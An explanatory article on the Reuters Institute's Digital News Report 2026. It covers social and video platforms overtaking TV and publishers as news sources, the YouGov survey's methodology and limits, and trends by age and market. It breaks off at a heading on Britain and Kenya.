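# The Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2026: platforms, publishers, AI and trust in news

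## What the Digital News Report is and what it found in 2026

The Digital News Report is a yearly survey of how people get their news. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at the University of Oxford, has published it since 2012. The 2026 edition appeared on 16 June and covers 97,520 adults in 48 markets (countries and territories). Its main finding, according to the executive summary, *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), is that social media and video networks such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok were the most widely used source of news for the first time in the average across all markets. Of the people surveyed, 54% said they had used these networks for news in the last week, compared with 52% for television and 51% for the websites and apps of news organisations.

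Social media and video networks have a narrow lead, which owes more to the decline of older sources than to their own growth. Since 2020, use of television news has fallen by 13 percentage points (pp) and use of news organisations' sites and apps by 12pp, both from above 60%. Use of social media and video networks stayed roughly level over the same period, with a rise of 3pp in the last year. Jim Egan, the lead author, calls the change "a drift rather than a shift". The industry already knows about television's decline, but Egan thinks fewer people have noticed that news sites and apps, which publishers have spent a decade developing, have been losing users about as fast.

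### Who makes it and who reads it

The Institute is part of Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations. YouGov, a market research company with a panel of more than 30 million people, carries out the survey online. The 2026 survey ran in late January and early February. The main sponsor is the Google News Initiative, Google's programme for supporting journalism.

This is the fifteenth edition and the first with Egan in charge. Nic Newman, a former BBC journalist and now a digital media consultant, led the previous fourteen. Egan was chief executive of BBC Global News and director of strategy at Ofcom, the British communications regulator. The chapters have different authors, who are listed on the project's home page, the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* (2026). Amy Ross Arguedas wrote about AI chatbots, Craig T. Robertson about video, and Richard Fletcher about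 why television, newspapers and radio lose their audiences. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen wrote about impartiality, Egan about public service news, and Newman about people who publish news under their own names on social media. A page on each market follows the chapters.

The report is valuable largely because the Institute asks new samples of people many of the same questions every year, which lets readers follow one habit in one country over a decade. The Institute also releases the questionnaire and data tables under a licence that encourages reuse.

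The report's most obvious readers are people who run newsrooms. Press Gazette (2026), a British trade publication, picked out the findings that news publishers should know, and GIJN's *‘Unsettled Time’* (2026), from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, summarised the results for reporters. Librarians and researchers also follow the report. The National Diet Library's *英・ロイター研究所、“Digital News Report 2026”を公開* (2026) is a Japanese notice of the new 178-page edition. Media regulators in Britain, Ireland and the Netherlands are among the report's supporters. The data are also used after the launch. In November 2026, with a snap general election coming in Spain, Eduardo Suárez used more than ten years of survey answers from Spain for the Reuters Institute's *Shrinking interest and divided trust* (2026), a briefing on how Spaniards get their news.

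### What the headline compares

The Reuters Institute announced the results in a press release titled *Platforms overtake publishers to become the leading sources of news globally* (2026). Press Gazette used almost the same words, and most people who have heard of the 2026 edition have probably heard it summarized this way. The headline is a fair summary, but several of its terms have a narrower meaning in the survey than in ordinary speech.

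A publisher is an organisation that produces news, such as a newspaper, broadcaster or online outlet. A platform is a third-party service through which people reach news. Egan counts social media, video networks and, more recently, AI chatbots as platforms. The distinction depends on who runs the service, regardless of who produced the news. Someone who watches a BBC report on YouTube and names YouTube as their source is counted in the 54%. If they had watched it in the BBC's own app, they would be counted in the 51% who used what the industry calls owned and operated sites, shortened here to "own sites and apps". Egan says that people on social media and video networks will often be consuming news from established providers, so the 54% shows where people get news but is a poor guide to who produced it.

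The three leading percentages measure weekly use, the share of respondents who used a source for news at least once in the last week. Respondents can tick as many sources as apply, so the figures add up to far more than 100%. For example, 10% of respondents used AI chatbots for news, but adding chatbots to social media and video networks raises the combined figure only from 54% to 56%. This means about eight in ten people who used a chatbot for news also used social media or video networks for news.

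Weekly use is also a low bar, since seeing one clip in passing counts as much as reading for an hour every morning. The survey therefore has a follow-up question in which respondents choose one main source from those they used that week. Social media and video networks are the main source for 30%, up from 22% five years ago, though many more people use them weekly.

"Overtake" also needs careful reading. The comparison is between one category of platform and, separately, television and publishers' own sites and apps, not between everyone who used a platform and everyone who used any publisher. Someone who watched the evening bulletin and then scrolled through Instagram counts towards both sides. Only 12% of respondents, far below the 54%, got news from social media and video networks and nowhere else. That share has still doubled since 2020, and the Institute takes it seriously because many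 of these people seem to have given up looking for news and see it only when they are online for some other reason.

A "global" figure in the Digital News Report is an average over the 48 markets, with about 2,000 respondents in each, so Denmark counts as much as India. The markets together contain more than half the world's population, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*, but the average does not estimate what that population does. Mainland China is not included, and respondents in India and three African countries are mostly younger English-speakers. The average also hides a difference between markets. Social media and video networks lead publishers' own sites and apps in 30 markets. The markets where sites and apps still lead are all in Europe, apart from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore.

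### Why it matters where the reading happens

Where people read or watch news matters to publishers mostly because it affects their income, even if much of the news on platforms comes from publishers.

On its own site, a publisher sells the advertising, can ask visitors to register or subscribe, learns which articles they read, and can suggest what to read next. On a platform, another company sells the advertising, decides which posts appear in each user's feed, and holds the data on who saw them. It may share some of the income with the publisher, as YouTube does with many of its channels, or none. Someone who reads a headline and short summary on Facebook and scrolls on has learned something, but the newspaper that paid the reporter has usually earned nothing from her. The newspaper has a chance to earn money if she follows the link to the original page, which is called a click-through.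 Publishers call visits that come through links on other services referral traffic, and many rely on it for their business.

The executive summary says the potential for earning money is greatest "on site". Fewer visits also mean fewer potential subscribers, it adds, because people rarely pay for a newspaper whose site they never visit. So far, the share of people who pay for online news has not fallen. It is 17% in the 20 countries where the Institute tracks it, the same as a year earlier.

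### The other main results

Besides the change of order, the Reuters Institute reports these results for 2026. The figures are averages over all 48 markets.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Trust in news | 37% agree that they can trust most news most of the time, the lowest share since the Institute began to ask in 2015 |
| AI chatbots | 10% use them for news each week, up from 7% in 2025 |
| Online news video | 77% watch it each week, and for the first time a majority does so in every market |
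| News creators | 27% get some news from individuals or small groups who focus on news and publish mainly on social media and video networks |
| Interest in news | The share who are very or extremely interested has fallen by 13pp since 2021 |
| False information | 62% are concerned about it, up 4pp in a year |
| Impartiality | 45% prefer news that does not take sides, more than twice the share who prefer news that matches their own view |

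Egan calls it an apparent paradox that people get more of their news through platforms while trusting the news less and worrying more about misinformation and the effects of platforms on society. His partial explanation is that people have always trusted social media less than established news media, so overall trust in news tends to fall as people get more of their news from social media. Trust in the most widely used individual news brands has held up better.

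### The claim about AI crawlers

People often cite these results alongside the claim that a growing number of news sites block AI crawlers by default. An AI crawler is a program that fetches web pages for an AI company, which may use them to train a model, build a search index or answer a user's question. A site that blocks by default refuses every crawler except those on an approved list.

The statement comes from another source. The Digital News Report's executive summary, its chapter on AI chatbots and the press release contain no count of sites that block crawlers. The survey could hardly have produced one, because its respondents are readers and viewers, who have no reason to know which programs a newspaper's web server blocks.

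Researchers check whether news sites block AI crawlers by inspecting the sites themselves. Most sites keep a public text file, robots.txt, that states which crawlers may fetch which pages, though crawler operators can ignore it. *SA news sites block AI scrapers at half the rate* (2026), a chart from the South African news outlet Daily Maverick, uses an inspection of 263 South African news sites in May 2026. It compares them with leading publishers in richer countries, which the Reuters Institute counted in 2023. The Institute published that count separately from the survey, which may be how the claim came to be attached to the survey. The South African count includes any site that refuses at least one AI crawler by name, even if it lets all the others in, so it measures a weaker form of blocking than the claim suggests.

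A figure on Google calls for the same caution, although it does appear in the executive summary. Visits from Google's ordinary search results to more than 2,500 sites fell by a third. This figure comes from the analytics company Chartbeat, via an earlier publication by Newman, and not from the survey. The survey found much less change. The share of respondents who mainly reach online news through search fell by 3 percentage points among those under 35 and was unchanged among older people. Both findings can be true, because people may search for news as often as before but click on fewer of the results, especially now that Google places AI-written answers above some of them.

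A survey can record how people search but will miss most of the clicks that publishers lose, so the Digital News Report needs other evidence alongside it. Other surveys put similar questions to different samples, and audience meters record what a panel of people watches or visits without relying on their memory. Traffic records show how many visits publishers receive and through which links. Company accounts show whether the loss of visits has reduced publishers' income. News sites' robots.txt files show the rules they set for crawlers.

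## How the survey was made and what its percentages can show

The Digital News Report's percentages come from members of online panels, the pools of volunteers that polling companies keep for surveys. According to the Reuters Institute's *Methodology*, YouGov ran the online questionnaire from mid-January to the end of February 2026, with an average of about 2,030 respondents in each of the 48 markets. How well the respondents represent the wider population depends partly on how YouGov chose them and partly on who never joins a panel.

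### How YouGov builds a sample

David Eastbury, a research director at YouGov, described the procedure in a note that the Reuters Institute (2018) published with an earlier edition. YouGov recruits panel members through advertising and partner websites, and records traits such as age and gender when they join. For each survey, it invites only a group of members chosen to resemble the population. They log in with a password and can answer only once, whereas anyone who finds the link can answer an open web poll. In some markets YouGov also uses other companies' panels. The Reuters Institute named five of these companies in its 2022 methodology, including Dynata and Toluna, and said the mix changes from time to time.

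YouGov uses quotas to keep each sample in proportion to the country's adult population. If people over 55 make up 40% of adults, it aims for about 800 of them among 2,000 respondents. The 2026 survey had quotas for age, gender and region in every market, and for education everywhere except Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, Peru and Thailand. In 13 markets YouGov also set quotas for how people voted in the last national election, which matters because supporters of different parties often use and trust different outlets. The University of Navarra's *Methodology* (2026), from the Institute's Spanish partners, lists these markets: the United States, Canada, Australia and ten European countries, including Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The samples in Brazil and India had no voting quota, so they could lean towards one political camp without anyone noticing.

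YouGov then weights the answers, counting some people's replies slightly more than others'. This usually changes the results little when the quotas have worked. In Eastbury's example, men are 48% of the electorate but 50% of a sample of 1,000, so YouGov counts the 500 men as 480 and the 500 women as 520. If 60% of the men and 50% of the women watch television news, the raw figure is 55% and the weighted figure is 54.8%.

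Quotas and weighting cannot correct for a difference that YouGov does not measure. Quotas can supply enough 70-year-olds, but those who signed up to an online panel may well get more of their news online than those who did not. Giving the panel members' answers extra weight would not remove that difference.

### People the panels do not reach

The problem is worst in India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, where an online survey can represent few people beyond younger English-speakers. YouGov ran the survey in these countries mostly in English and, in Kenya and Nigeria, accepted only people aged 18 to 50. Indians could choose Hindi and Kenyans could choose Swahili, but the vast majority took the English version. A percentage for India therefore leaves out most Indians, including the 30% who have no internet access.

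The same problem is milder elsewhere. Older and poorer people are less likely to be online, and those who join a survey panel are probably not typical of their group. The Reuters Institute acknowledges that its samples overstate online news use and understate the use of television, radio and print, and it advises readers to treat the results as describing the online population. It expects the difference between the online and whole populations to be small in Northern and Western Europe, where more than 95% of people typically have internet access.

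Eastbury was more confident in 2018. He wrote that careful selection and weighting make YouGov's results representative of everyone in a country, including people without internet access, and he cited research that found the views of people with and without access mostly indistinguishable. This argument supports results about opinions better than results about habits, because people who are offline may well have the same political views as people who are online, but they can't have watched the news on YouTube last week.

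Social networks lead television by only 54% to 52% in the headline average, so leaving out people who are offline could change the order. If the survey measured the online population perfectly, and another 5% of adults were offline, used no social networks and watched television news as often as everyone else, including them would cut the networks' figure to 51% and leave television at 52%. The real offline population across the 48 markets is probably larger than 5% and probably watches more television than average. The headline order therefore describes people who are online and might not hold for all adults.

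### Why there is no margin of error

Pollsters often publish a margin of error, such as plus or minus three points. The calculation assumes a random sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. For a proportion p in a sample of n people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If pollsters drew many such samples, about 95% of them would give a result within that margin of the true figure.

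People choose to join YouGov's panel, so nobody knows how likely a given person was to end up in its sample, and the formula for a margin of sampling error can't be used without that probability. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, calls it misleading to report such a margin for a volunteer sample, as the American pollster Gary Langer recalled in *Opt-in Online Research* (2026), a talk at the association's conference. The Institute follows that advice and prints no margins. The association also wants researchers to avoid calling such samples representative, but the Institute, in a set of questions and answers on its *United Kingdom* page (2026), describes its respondents as being as representative of national populations as possible.

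The Institute uses a rule of thumb instead of a margin of error. It treats differences of 2 percentage points or less between groups or years as unlikely to mean anything, and generally leaves them out of the text. Comparing this threshold with the margins of error that random samples would have gives a sense of how strict it is.

| Random sample | Margin for one percentage near 50% | Gap between two such samples that chance could explain |
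|---|---|---|
| 200 people, such as one age group in one market | 6.9pp | 9.8pp |
| 1,000 people | 3.1pp | 4.4pp |
| 2,000 people, about the size of one market's sample | 2.2pp | 3.1pp |
| 97,520 people, the whole survey | 0.3pp | 0.4pp |

The last column applies to year-to-year changes, because both years' figures carry some error. For a percentage near 50% in a single market, a change of about 3pp could be chance, so the Institute's rule is a little lenient. The University of Navarra tells its readers that samples of about 2,000 usually need a difference of at least three points. The rule is about right for small percentages. If 10% of people in a market do something, chance can account for a change of about 1.9pp.

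Percentages for age groups within a market are much less precise, because a sample of 2,000 may contain only about 200 people under 25. A seven-point change in a group that small could easily be noise. The Institute also warns that even its relatively large samples are too small to analyse many minority groups meaningfully.

By the table's calculations, which cover only random sampling error, a change of 2pp in the average of all 48 markets would be far beyond chance. If online panels overstate the use of social networks by three points in every market, the average will also be three points too high, however many people YouGov surveys. A change over time is more reliable than a level, because an error of the same size in both years cancels out.

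The Institute used to show trust in individual news brands as a bar chart. Some people read it as a ranking of the most and least trusted outlets, although the survey asks about only 15 or so brands in each country and many of the gaps between them are tiny. The Institute now lists the brands alphabetically. Its partners at Navarra still rank the Spanish brands from most to least trusted, with a warning beside the chart.

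### What a "global" average describes

An average that counts countries equally can differ from one weighted by population. Weekly use of social media for news is 40% in Britain, which has 70 million people, and 69% in Peru, which has about 35 million. Counting the two countries equally gives 54.5%, the figure for the average country. Weighting them by population gives (40 × 70 + 69 × 35) ÷ 105, or 49.7%, the figure for the average person. Both are correct, but they differ by almost five points, more than twice the gap that the Institute regards as meaningful.

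The "global" average of all 48 markets also leaves it unclear whether platforms are ahead in most countries, among most people, or both. Depending on the results in the largest countries, platforms could be ahead by one measure and behind by the other.

The Institute still has a good reason not to weight by population. If it did, India would account for about a third of the average, although its sample leaves out most Indians. The result would seem closer to a global average but depend heavily on one of the least representative samples in the survey.

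In 2018 the Reuters Institute said its aggregate figures were "meant only to indicate overall tendencies" and asked readers to treat them with caution. The main finding of the 2026 edition is also an aggregate figure. Figures for single markets are usually more reliable, at least where nearly everyone is online.

### Comparisons between years

The survey has changed in several ways, which can make its trends less reliable. It covered 46 markets in 2021 and covers 48 now, but this has little effect on the averages. If 46 markets averaged 50% and two new ones were both at 70%, the average would rise only to 50.8%.

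Until 2020 the Institute also screened out people who had not used any news in the past month, but since 2021 it has kept them in. They make up about 2 or 3% of the starting sample in a typical market, though the figure was as high as 8% in the United States in 2018. If 60% of news users watch television news, including non-users as 3% of the sample lowers that figure to 58.2%. The Institute says the change has not significantly affected its comparisons, but that some figures for Britain, the United States and Australia moved by one or two points. The change may account for about one point of the 13-point fall in television use since 2020, but not for the rest.

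The 2026 survey incorrectly presented the names of individual networks, such as Facebook, X and Instagram. In the second half of March, YouGov therefore repeated the questions about which networks people use, for news and for any purpose, in every market. It used the same quotas but only 1,000 respondents in each market. The 2026 figures for TikTok or Instagram thus come from a smaller sample and a later month than the figure for social media and video networks as a whole. If both samples were random, chance could produce a gap of 3.8 percentage points between 1,000 people in 2026 and 2,000 people in 2025. The news may also have differed. By the last week of March the Institute was asking Americans how they followed the war in Iran, and during a war people may turn to platforms that they would not otherwise use for news.

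YouGov also repeated the American questions on paying for online news. The share who pay was 13% in the original answers and 16% in the new ones, and the Institute uses the 16%. Random samples of 2,000 and 1,000 people would rarely differ by more than 2.7pp at that level, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The methodology gives no reason for repeating the questions, but it warns that other reports may still use the 13%. The gap is a useful measure of the survey's precision, because the same company ran both polls a few weeks apart with the same quotas, and the second figure was almost a quarter higher than the first.

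The Institute ran a third repoll, in Colombia, because two well-known radio stations, Caracol Radio and W Radio, merged during the fieldwork. It asked again about the reach of news brands and trust in them.

The 2018 survey had a similar fault. People in 14 countries could take it only on a desktop or laptop computer, so that year's figures for computer use in those countries may be too high. The Institute disclosed this fault too, but someone who takes a single number from an old chart is unlikely to see the note.

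### Answers from memory

Every figure on news use depends on what people remember and are willing to report, and people forget, guess or round up. They may also disagree about what news is. In late 2025 the Institute held ten long interviews in each of Britain, the United States, Argentina and Norway to find out what people count as news. The 2026 edition includes some quotations from these interviews, which illustrate how people think but can't show how common a view is.

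Questions about brands rely more on people's memories. Respondents see a list and pick the brands they used "via websites, apps, social media, and other forms of Internet access". Someone who saw a Sky News clip on Facebook has to remember that it came from Sky. If she does, she counts towards Sky's online reach just like someone who opened the Sky News app, so a publisher cannot tell from the percentage how many people came to its own site. A brand's online and offline figures also overlap, so adding them together would count many people twice.

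The Reuters Institute tells readers not to expect these figures to match website statistics or audience ratings such as those of BARB, which measures television viewing in Britain. The institute's *Survey Methodology for the 2020 Digital News Report* (2020) notes that a survey can cover one person's news use across radio, messaging apps and newspapers, while web-tracking data can be incomplete. Of these tools, only the survey can measure whether people trust what they read.

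An online form has an advantage over a telephone call for questions of opinion. People tend to give safer answers when an interviewer is listening. Eastbury cites a 2010 experiment in which Chang and Krosnick randomly assigned people to answer either on a computer or aloud to an interviewer. Those at the computer were less likely to give consecutive items the same rating, and the order of the options influenced them less. These differences matter in a questionnaire that asks people to rate about 15 news brands in a row.

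### Answers that are not honest

Panel members usually earn a reward for each survey, which gives some of them a reason to rush through as many as they can. Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, calls them bogus respondents. It considers them mainly a threat to opt-in polls, whose participants signed themselves up, and regards random samples recruited offline as generally immune, although these have other difficulties. Pew runs a panel of the second kind, so it is comparing a rival method with its own, but it supports its view with a 2023 study that checked survey answers against reliable benchmarks. In that study, errors in opt-in samples were nearly twice as large for young adults and for Hispanic people as for the population in general. Bogus respondents often claim to belong to these groups, perhaps because researchers especially want to recruit them.

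In one well-known case, a poll by YouGov and *The Economist* seemed to find that many young Americans denied the Holocaust. When Pew asked its random sample about the Holocaust in 2024, very few denied it, according to Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*.

False answers distort figures for rare behaviour the most. Suppose 5% of a sample are bogus respondents and half of them tick any given box. Something that 7% of honest respondents do will then appear as 9%, while something that 54% do will still appear as 54%. In the Digital News Report, the figures for AI chatbots and paying subscribers are more vulnerable to this error than those for television, and the figures for people under 25 are more vulnerable than those for older people. A constant share of false answers would inflate the figures by about the same amount every year without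 creating a trend, so year-to-year growth is harder to dismiss as the result of false answers.

YouGov has ways to catch such people, but in at least one recent survey it did not use them. The Bible Society, a British Christian charity, had reported that monthly churchgoing among 18- to 24-year-olds rose from 4% in 2018 to 16% in 2024. It withdrew the claim in 2026 after YouGov acknowledged that it had failed to switch on its anti-fraud checks, according to Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026). The checks should have removed duplicate answers, people outside Britain and people who had simply clicked through, according to Christian Today's *Christians take stock after withdrawal of Bible Society's ‘Quiet Revival’ report*. YouGov's chief executive apologised and took full responsibility. YouGov will repeat the survey with tighter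 controls, according to *No revival in sight*, an article from the British social research institute NatCen.

That survey's failure shows how large an error a well-known polling company can miss, though it is not evidence of a similar error in the Digital News Report. The false rise was 12 points, six times the difference that the Institute advises readers to ignore. It persisted for about a year, even though pollsters had pointed out that other studies contradicted it. Ignoring small differences does not protect readers against an error of this kind, and the best defence is a second survey that finds its respondents in another way.

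Criticism of the 2026 edition has been milder. In an editor's note, the technology news site DigiconAsia praised the report for being open about its method. It also warned readers of three limits, all of which the Institute itself publishes: the survey samples people only online, relies on self-reported answers, and represents national populations only to a limited extent.

### Who pays for it

The report's main sponsor is the Google News Initiative, and its other supporters include YouTube, BBC News and Ofcom. The Institute's core funding comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, according to a profile by the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe. Several of these organisations have a stake in the results. Google owns YouTube, one of the networks in the survey's most-used category, and its search engine sends readers to publishers. Respondents rate their trust in the BBC and other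 brands, and Ofcom regulates British broadcasters.

These interests do not all favour the same findings. Google might like to see YouTube's reach confirmed, but evidence that platforms now come between publishers and their readers is also useful to regulators who want to restrain Google. A sponsor would find it hard to change how 97,520 people answer. It could more plausibly affect which questions the Institute asks, since space in the questionnaire is limited. The Institute publishes the full questionnaire, so outsiders can partly check for this by looking at its subjects and wording, though they cannot see which questions the Institute considered and left out.

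## Survey answers on where people get their news

In 2021, television was the most widely used news source in the survey, at 64%, followed by publishers' own sites and apps at 63% and social media and video networks at 56%. The networks now rank first, although all three sources have fewer users than in 2021. *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026) gives the 2021 figures and the changes over the last year, from which the 2025 figures below are calculated.

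| Used for news in the last week | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 | Change since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 64% | 54% | 52% | −12pp |
| Publishers' own sites and apps | 63% | 53% | 51% | −12pp |
| Social media and video networks | 56% | 51% | 54% | −2pp |

Television led the networks by 8pp in 2021 and now trails them by 2pp. Both declined over those years, but television lost 12pp while the networks lost only a little. Publishers' sites and apps also fell more than the networks, going from 7pp ahead of them to 3pp behind.

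Television was still 3pp ahead of the networks in 2025. The networks then gained 3pp while television lost 2pp, so their growth explains more than half of the 5pp shift. If the networks had stayed at 51%, television would still be the most widely used source by one point. Five years of losses had reduced the older sources' lead, but the order changed in 2026 because the networks also grew.

Many people use fewer news sources than they did. Far fewer people moved to another source than gave up television news or publishers' sites. Weekly use of news podcasts is 11%, the same as last year, and use of AI chatbots for news started from a very low base.

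### How much of a lead it is

The Reuters Institute tells readers to disregard differences of up to 2 percentage points. The networks' lead over television is within that margin, while their lead over publishers' sites and apps is just above it. The survey also misses people who are offline, and including them could plausibly put television back in front.

The introduction to the executive summary puts the networks ahead of both television and publishers' sites and apps. In the first of the main findings, the Reuters Institute makes a safer comparison, calling the networks the most widely used way to get *online* news, ahead of publishers' sites and apps.

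Adding AI chatbots raises the figure for platforms to 56% and doubles their lead over television to 4 percentage points. However, this combines two kinds of platform while leaving publishers' channels separate. A fairer test of whether platforms have overtaken publishers would also combine television, radio, print and publishers' sites. Publishers almost certainly still reach more people directly than platforms do. Only 12% of respondents relied on social media and video networks alone, so nearly all of the other 88% must have used another source that week, and publishers run most of those sources.

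### Facebook's decision to show more news

Some of the networks' growth in the last year may be due more to a change at Facebook than to what people wanted. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in 2025 that it would put more news on Facebook. Tobitt writes that Facebook's use for news began to grow again after an algorithm change made publishers' posts more prominent. The Institute thinks Meta's decision probably affected its survey results.

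Someone can move into the 54% without changing her habits. For example, a woman who opens Facebook every day to look at photographs of her nieces may have seen no news there in January 2025. If she scrolls past two or three headlines a week a year later, she may tick social media when YouGov asks which sources she used for news.

The survey can't measure how much of the 3pp rise came about this way, because respondents don't know why a post appeared in their feed. Use of the networks for news rose in 22 of the 48 markets. A single worldwide cause would probably have raised it in more, unless the change took effect unevenly or mattered less where few people use Facebook. Still, the decision is the most specific explanation available, and it surprised part of the industry. In the first episode of the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Jim Egan said that many news executives had told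 the Institute they were giving Facebook a lower priority.

If Meta's decision did matter, the networks' lead over television is less secure than it looks from the trend. Meta could show people less news next year, and the networks could then fall behind television again even if nobody watched more of it.

### The source people rely on most

Weekly use of the networks for news has barely changed since 2021, going from 56% to 54% of respondents, but the share who name them as their main source of news has risen from 22% to 30%. Among people who use the networks for news, the share who call them their main source has therefore grown from about four in ten (22 ÷ 56) to more than half (30 ÷ 54).

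This is better evidence of a lasting change than the order of the three weekly figures. It does not depend on a 2pp gap, and seeing a few extra headlines on Facebook would not lead many people to call it their most important source. The share also rose in countries with very different habits. In the last year it went up by 4pp to 18% in Germany, where few people have relied on the networks for news, and by 8pp to 48% in Indonesia.

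This measure can rise even if people don't like the networks more, because some may have stopped using other sources. For example, someone might get most of their news from television and some from YouTube. If they stop watching television, YouTube becomes their main source even if they spend no more time on it. The Reuters Institute thinks some people find the networks a better way to get news, while others have dropped the alternatives.

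The share of people who use only these networks for news rose from 6% in 2020 to 12%, but nearly four in five of those who use them for news also get news somewhere else.

### Age

Among people aged 18 to 24, 52% say that social media, video networks or AI chatbots are their main source of news, 32 percentage points more than the next most popular source. Tobitt puts the share at 44% for people aged 25 to 34. Television is the main source for people aged 45 and over, according to the written report, though Egan gave the age as 55 in the podcast.

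Publishers' own sites and apps are no longer the most common main source of news in any age group. People under 35 have been abandoning them faster than television news, even though publishers built them largely to reach young people. Egan told the Reuters Institute's listeners that use of news sites and apps among people over 55 has not changed in five years. The whole decline since 2021 therefore comes from younger and middle-aged people, and the audience for news sites is starting to look older, as the television audience did earlier.

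Younger and older people seem to get their news from different places even during a big story. In late March 2026, the Institute asked Americans about the best way to follow the war in Iran. People under 35 were more than twice as likely as older people to choose social media and video networks, while older people were about twice as likely to choose television. Of those over 35, 19% relied mainly on news sites and apps. Among younger Americans, the share who relied mainly on news sites was no larger than the share who were not following the war at all.

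### People who stopped and people who never started

Use of a news source can fall because people abandon it or because new people never take it up. Until this year, the survey could not distinguish these causes. Richard Fletcher, the Reuters Institute's director of research, separates them in a chapter of the 2026 edition, *The different reasons why television, newspapers, and radio are losing their news audiences* (2026). In 45 markets, YouGov asked people who had not used a source in the last week whether they had ever used it weekly.

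For television news, 52% are current users, 27% are lapsed users who once watched every week, and 14% have never watched regularly. The other 7% did not know. Fletcher calculates two rates from these answers:

- The adoption rate is the share of people who have ever used the source weekly, which for television is 52% + 27% = 79%.
- The retention rate is the share of those people who still use it, which for television is 52 ÷ 79, or 66%.

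| Source | Adoption rate | Retention rate | Current weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television news | 79% | 66% | 52% |
| Publishers' own sites and apps | 71% | about 72% | 51% |
| Radio news | 53% | 39% | about 21% |
| Newspapers | 49% | 27% | about 13% |

Fletcher gives the adoption rates and most of the retention rates. The figures marked "about" follow from multiplying or dividing the others.

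About half of adults have never read a newspaper weekly, and nearly three-quarters of those who once did have stopped. By contrast, most people have watched television news regularly at some point, so most of those who don't watch now used to. The same is true of publishers' sites and apps, although they are decades newer.

The difference between age groups is largest for television. Of people aged 35 and over who have ever watched television news weekly, 71% still do. Among those aged 18 to 34, only 51% still do, even though they have had far fewer years to stop. Since 72% of the younger group have watched weekly at some point, about 37% of the whole group do so now. At the older group's retention rate, 51% of the whole group would.

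Some of these younger people may never have chosen to watch television news. A 25-year-old who saw the bulletin every evening because her parents had it on would probably count as a lapsed viewer after leaving home. The questions don't separate such cases from people who tired of the news. That explanation is weaker for publishers' sites and apps, which people usually open for themselves. Younger and older people are equally likely to have used those sites weekly at some time, but retention is 10 percentage points lower among the young.

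### Will the young pick up older habits?

Fletcher thinks older people use more television and print because they grew up with them, and that age itself has little to do with it. Publishers have long hoped that young people will start following the news as they settle down, as earlier generations seemed to, but he thinks people who never formed the habit are unlikely to do so at 50.

His case is strongest for newspapers, which only 37% of people under 35 have ever read weekly. The executive summary gives 56% as the share of young people who have never regularly read a newspaper, but according to its text, that figure covers only 18- to 24-year-olds who had not read one in the last week. The equivalent figure for television is 21%.

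The German broadcaster DW reported Egan as saying that young people are "not only leaving" news coverage and that most are "not even starting" to follow it. The second claim fits newspapers but not television or news sites, each of which around seven in ten people under 35 have used weekly.

It is harder to say whether those people will return, because the survey samples different people each year instead of following the same people through life. Someone who gave up television news at 22 and went back to it at 35 would be counted as a current user, so the retention rate doesn't show how often people return. People might still go back to a source they already know, even if Fletcher is right that they rarely take one up for the first time in middle age.

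Other answers give publishers little reason for optimism. Most people of every age say that when, where and how often they get news varies from day to day, and the young are the least likely to have a routine. Even settled adults may no longer set aside a fixed time for the news. At the Reuters Institute's launch event, Simon Robinson, executive editor of the news agency Reuters, described the hope that young people whom publishers reach on platforms will subscribe once they have jobs. He doubted that this would happen as it used to, and did not expect them to start watching the evening news. Some publishers are changing their own products instead. Watson, a Swiss news site, has added a mode that works like TikTok's feed.

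People who stop using one news source may stop getting news altogether. Of those who used to watch television news every week and stopped, 9% now use none of the sources in the survey. This group makes up only about 2.4% of all respondents.

### Five markets

The average combines countries where the same change in order has come about in different ways, and some where it has not happened.

#### Brazil

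In Brazil, social media overtook television as a news source during the pandemic, well before it did so in the global average. In the Reuters Institute briefing *New platforms and shrinking trust* (2026), Eduardo Suárez reviewed more than a decade of survey answers and found that use of social media for news had fallen by 19 percentage points in ten years. Use of almost every other source fell too, and only AI chatbots are growing. Brazil is an extreme case of the global pattern, in which social media can become the most used source while losing a large part of its news audience.

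Use of television news fell much faster among right-leaning Brazilians than among those on the left, with the steepest drop between 2020 and 2023, mostly under the right-wing president Jair Bolsonaro. The right's use of news websites also fell in those years, while the left has cut back on them in the last three years. During Bolsonaro's presidency, people on the right used social media more for news, but their use has since dropped by 18pp in four years, and the two sides are now about level.

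The proportion of Brazilians who share news has fallen by 20 percentage points in a decade, and the proportion who comment on it has fallen by 29 points. Suárez thinks this is probably a result of hostile political argument online. Trust in news fell by 23 points over the same period, to 36%, though between 47% and 62% of respondents trust each Brazilian news brand in the survey.

#### South Korea and Japan

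South Korea is one of about 18 markets where news sites and apps are still ahead of social media and video networks as sources of news. The Reuters Institute's *South Korea* page lists online portals such as Naver as the most widely used source, followed by television and then social media. Naver is a search engine and portal that shows articles from many publishers, so it stands between publishers and readers much as Facebook does. The two results are easiest to reconcile if people who read news on Naver count as users of news sites and apps. If so, comparing that category with social media makes Korean publishers look more independent than they are.

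Naver decides which outlets it will carry, which affects their traffic, influence and advertising income. A committee that had reviewed applications since 2015 stopped work in 2023 amid accusations of political bias, and Naver set up a new one in February 2026. Portals are slowly losing users. The Korea Press Foundation has recorded a fall every year since 2021, while the use of online video platforms for news more than doubled in a single year. The foundation's researchers say that short videos have increased total news use, so at least some of the growth in South Korea is additional and does not just reflect the decline of other sources.

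Japan's Yahoo! and LINE News, which belongs to the country's dominant messaging app, similarly combine other publishers' articles with their own. According to the Reuters Institute's *Japan* (2026) page, use of old and new media has stayed largely stable over the last year, except for chatbots. Newspapers still sell 24 million copies a day, about one for every five people, but circulation fell by 6.6% in a year, and 74 of 79 newspapers make less than 5% of their revenue from digital sales. In the third episode of the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Fletcher mentioned Japan's high newspaper circulation as a special case but added that offline news use is declining in basically every market. Japan may be following the other markets more slowly.

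#### Britain and Kenya

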